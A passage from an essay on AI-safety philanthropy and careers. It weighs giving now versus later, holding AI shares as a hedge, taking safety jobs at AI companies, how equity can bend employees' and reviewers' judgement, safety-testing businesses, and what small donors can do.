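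Some organisations will still go without the new donors' money, because they refuse it or are unlikely to be offered it. METR accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also refuses personal donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Transformer expects PauseAI and other groups that want to halt or slow AI development to get little from Anthropic's shareholders. A donor who works for a bank can give to all of these groups, but some would refuse her money if she worked at Anthropic.

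### Giving now or later

Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new biological threats, suggested in December 2025 that donors should give before Anthropic's money arrived. If a charity will soon have far more money, a dollar helps it more now than it will later. A gift in January 2027 might let a small organisation hire someone months before the large donors can sell their shares. Charities have reason not to hire based only on promises, because many lost grants they were counting on when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed in 2022.

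The case for waiting is that investments grow. If the engineer invests $100,000 at 20% a year, she has about $173,000 after three years. But suppose the field's budget doubles in that time, and each doubling does the same amount of good. A dollar then does half as much good as it would now, so her $173,000 achieves what $86,000 would achieve today. If she also allows for a 10% chance that the decisive period has passed and a 10% chance that she no longer wants to give, the figure falls to about $70,000.

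She would need a much higher return to justify waiting, or a reason to expect better opportunities later. She might have such a reason if she can't yet tell a good safety organisation from a bad one. A donor-advised fund, which holds money already committed to charity, would let her delay choosing an organisation but not take the money back. Money left in the fund wouldn't help the organisations that need it this winter.

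The military officer had a different reason to wait. He expected AI to destroy many office jobs by 2030 and leave most wealth with whoever already owned it, so he wanted to invest first and later help people who had nothing. A commenter replied that if he was right about AI, there were only five to ten years left to make it safe. The officer conceded that his plan made sense only for someone fairly optimistic about controlling AI and pessimistic about how governments would share its benefits. Waiting to give money makes more sense for helping people who lose their jobs than for preventing a catastrophe, because prevention has to be funded beforehand.

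Another commenter doubted that he could get rich enough for the plan to matter. If he started with £50,000, saved £110,000 a year and earned 10% annually, he would have about £635,000 after four years. That would put him in roughly the top 8% of British people by wealth, but the commenter guessed that more than 500 people in effective altruism would be richer by then.

The blogger Nottingham argues against earning to give on an ordinary salary, partly because cheaper AI may replace an engineer in a London technology job within two to six years. By then, the engineer would have donated less than $100,000 to $300,000, which would fund a post paying $200,000 a year for six to eighteen months. Nottingham thinks the engineer should make bigger bets or learn skills that will still be useful alongside AI, such as managing people. But on the same timeline, AI would also cut short a junior safety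 researcher's career. Someone who shares Nottingham's forecast but already has a well-paid job has a reason to donate quickly.

### AI shares as a hedge

Buying AI shares could give the engineer more money to donate if AI advances quickly, which may be when safety work needs it most. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran similarly argued in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017) that a charity owning shares in the companies it opposes will have more to spend when those companies do well and cause more harm.

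Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that $100,000 in AI shares becomes $250,000 if progress is fast and $50,000 if it is slow, while the same amount in an index fund grows to $150,000 either way. Both investments are worth $150,000 on average. If a donated dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast as when it is slow, donating the AI shares does a third more good on average than donating the index fund. If a dollar does only half as much good when progress is fast, donating the AI shares does about 22% less.

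A donated dollar could easily do less good after AI shares rise, because other donors own the same kind of shares. If Anthropic's share price rises fivefold, so does the value of its staff's pledges. In the extreme case where those pledges are the field's whole budget and each doubling of the budget does equal good, five dollars would do only as much good as one did before. Fast progress also leaves less time to train people. Holding AI shares as a hedge therefore works better for causes that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to fund.

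AI companies can also lose value while AI improves. In autumn 2026, OpenAI lowered its fundraising target, which had been at least $30 billion, after AI shares fell sharply, according to Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026). Investors worried about excessive spending on data centres and new obstacles to building them. Strict safety rules could also lower share prices, so an investor who supports such rules may have less to donate just after they pass.

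The purchase might also speed up AI, although Anthropic receives nothing directly if the engineer buys its shares from another investor. In the initial offering, Anthropic itself sold about 98% of the shares and raised roughly $79 billion. Her purchase would hardly affect what the company could build, but it might influence which safety rules she hopes for.

### Safety work inside an AI company

A safety job at an AI company comes with good pay, shares and access to models before release. Suppose the engineer would add 0.6 of a year's work at a charity. At an AI company she might add only 0.3, because the company could easily have hired somebody similar, but she could also donate $100,000. If half of that money leads to extra work at $200,000 per post per year, the donation adds 0.25, for a total of 0.55. The two jobs are then almost equally useful, and the company job would leave her much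 richer.

If her research also helps the company sell more powerful systems, the charity job could be clearly better. The company job could be better if she can do something there that outsiders can't. For example, she might find a dangerous fault in a model months before outsiders can access it, and persuade her managers to delay the release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, which suggests that employees who do this kind of work can affect decisions.

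Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, argues on practical grounds for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Insiders are well placed to find these measures. But they are also likely to own shares in their company, which may make them less willing to support measures that would slow it down.

The engineer should also ask about the terms of Anthropic's matching gifts before counting on them. The shares the company set aside for matching cover pledges made before 30 September 2026, so someone who joins later may not get a match.

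### Whether equity bends judgement

An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $400,000 if a six-month pause lowered the share price by 20%. She might still support the pause, but she would have a strong reason to look for flaws in the argument for it, and so would most of her colleagues.

Giving the money away doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, each will still have about $4 billion at the listing price. The share price also determines how much their charities receive, so a founder could sincerely believe that a higher valuation would save more lives. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funders of Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, but the nonprofit presumably still gains when the price rises.

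Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, the New York Times reported that June. After public criticism, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. According to NDTV, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the company in September 2026 before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans.

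These cases show that some people will act against their financial interests. We can't tell from them how many others stayed for the money, because an employee who stays for her shares looks much like one who stays out of conviction. Kokotajlo's shares threatened his freedom to say what he thought of OpenAI, as well as his judgement. A colleague who signed the agreement might have held the same opinion and been unable to express it.

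A person who leaves can speak more freely but usually has less influence over the next release. If everyone who worries about safety left, people who worry less would make the decisions. This is a good argument for some careful people to stay, but anyone whose shares haven't vested also has a financial reason to accept it. The engineer could test herself by writing down, before she joins, what the company would have to do to make her resign. She could also arrange to sell her shares as soon as the rules allow and invest the money in other companies.

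Anthropic has tried to limit the problem at board level. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can generally choose a majority of the board, and whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* quotes the Wall Street Journal's criticism that the trust's governing documents are not public. The trust also does nothing about the shares held by the staff who test the models and report the results.

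Outside reviewers can have similar conflicts. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has noted that its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review it. A nonprofit that gets half its budget from those employees could lose that funding by publishing a harsh report, even if none of them asks for a favourable one. In March 2026, Transformer found that METR had strict rules about such donations, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on them.

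### Businesses that sell safety

A business can sell safety when the buyer gets most of the benefit. If 100 banks would each avoid $50,000 a year in losses by testing their AI agents for hidden instructions, an engineer who sold the tests could charge each bank $20,000 and take in $2 million. In 2024, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which sold tests and protection for AI systems. Investors have also funded Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models and sells tools based on that research.

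A founder may add more than an employee because she can bring new money and jobs into the field. Nottingham therefore prefers creating new jobs, for example with venture capital, to taking existing ones. If a start-up has a one in five chance of growing to 50 people, and a fifth of their work reduces serious harm, its expected contribution equals that of two full-time specialists. If half of that work would have happened anyway, the start-up adds the equivalent of one specialist, about what the founder might have contributed by taking a hard-to-fill safety post.

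Her investors will want the company to grow, though, and the tests that sell best may not be the most important. No bank will pay much to find out whether a model could help somebody design a virus, because the benefit goes to everyone. The model's developer might pay if a law, an insurer or its own policy required the test. But then the engineer would depend on the developer she was testing, and a strict tester could lose customers to a lenient one.

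Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI systems are harder to measure than factory pollution, but the result suggests that a safety business would be more trustworthy if the companies it tests could not choose or dismiss it.

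### Without technical skill or much money

A school secretary with $5,000 in savings should probably keep most of it for emergencies. If she gives $500 a year to a safety organisation, she pays for about four and a half hours of work by a specialist who earns $200,000 a year. Her gift does more if it goes to a group that refuses money from AI companies or that those companies' employees tend not to fund.

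Her money also matters more in politics than it seems to. American law limits what one person can give directly to a candidate for Congress to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, so even a billionaire can give only seven times her $500. Donations to outside political groups have no such limit, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation. But her vote counts as much as a billionaire's, and she can write to her representative for free.

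She may also have some influence at work. If the school is about to buy an AI tutor, she can ask the seller who has tested it and what happens when it gives a child dangerous advice. If the tutor later gives such advice, she can report it to the AI Incident Database, even if she doesn't understand how the model works.

Her administrative experience could help a local campaign, but she shouldn't give up her job in the hope of getting one of the few paid posts at safety organisations. If she mainly wants to be reasonably sure her $500 does some good, one of the best global health charities is a better choice than most AI safety organisations.
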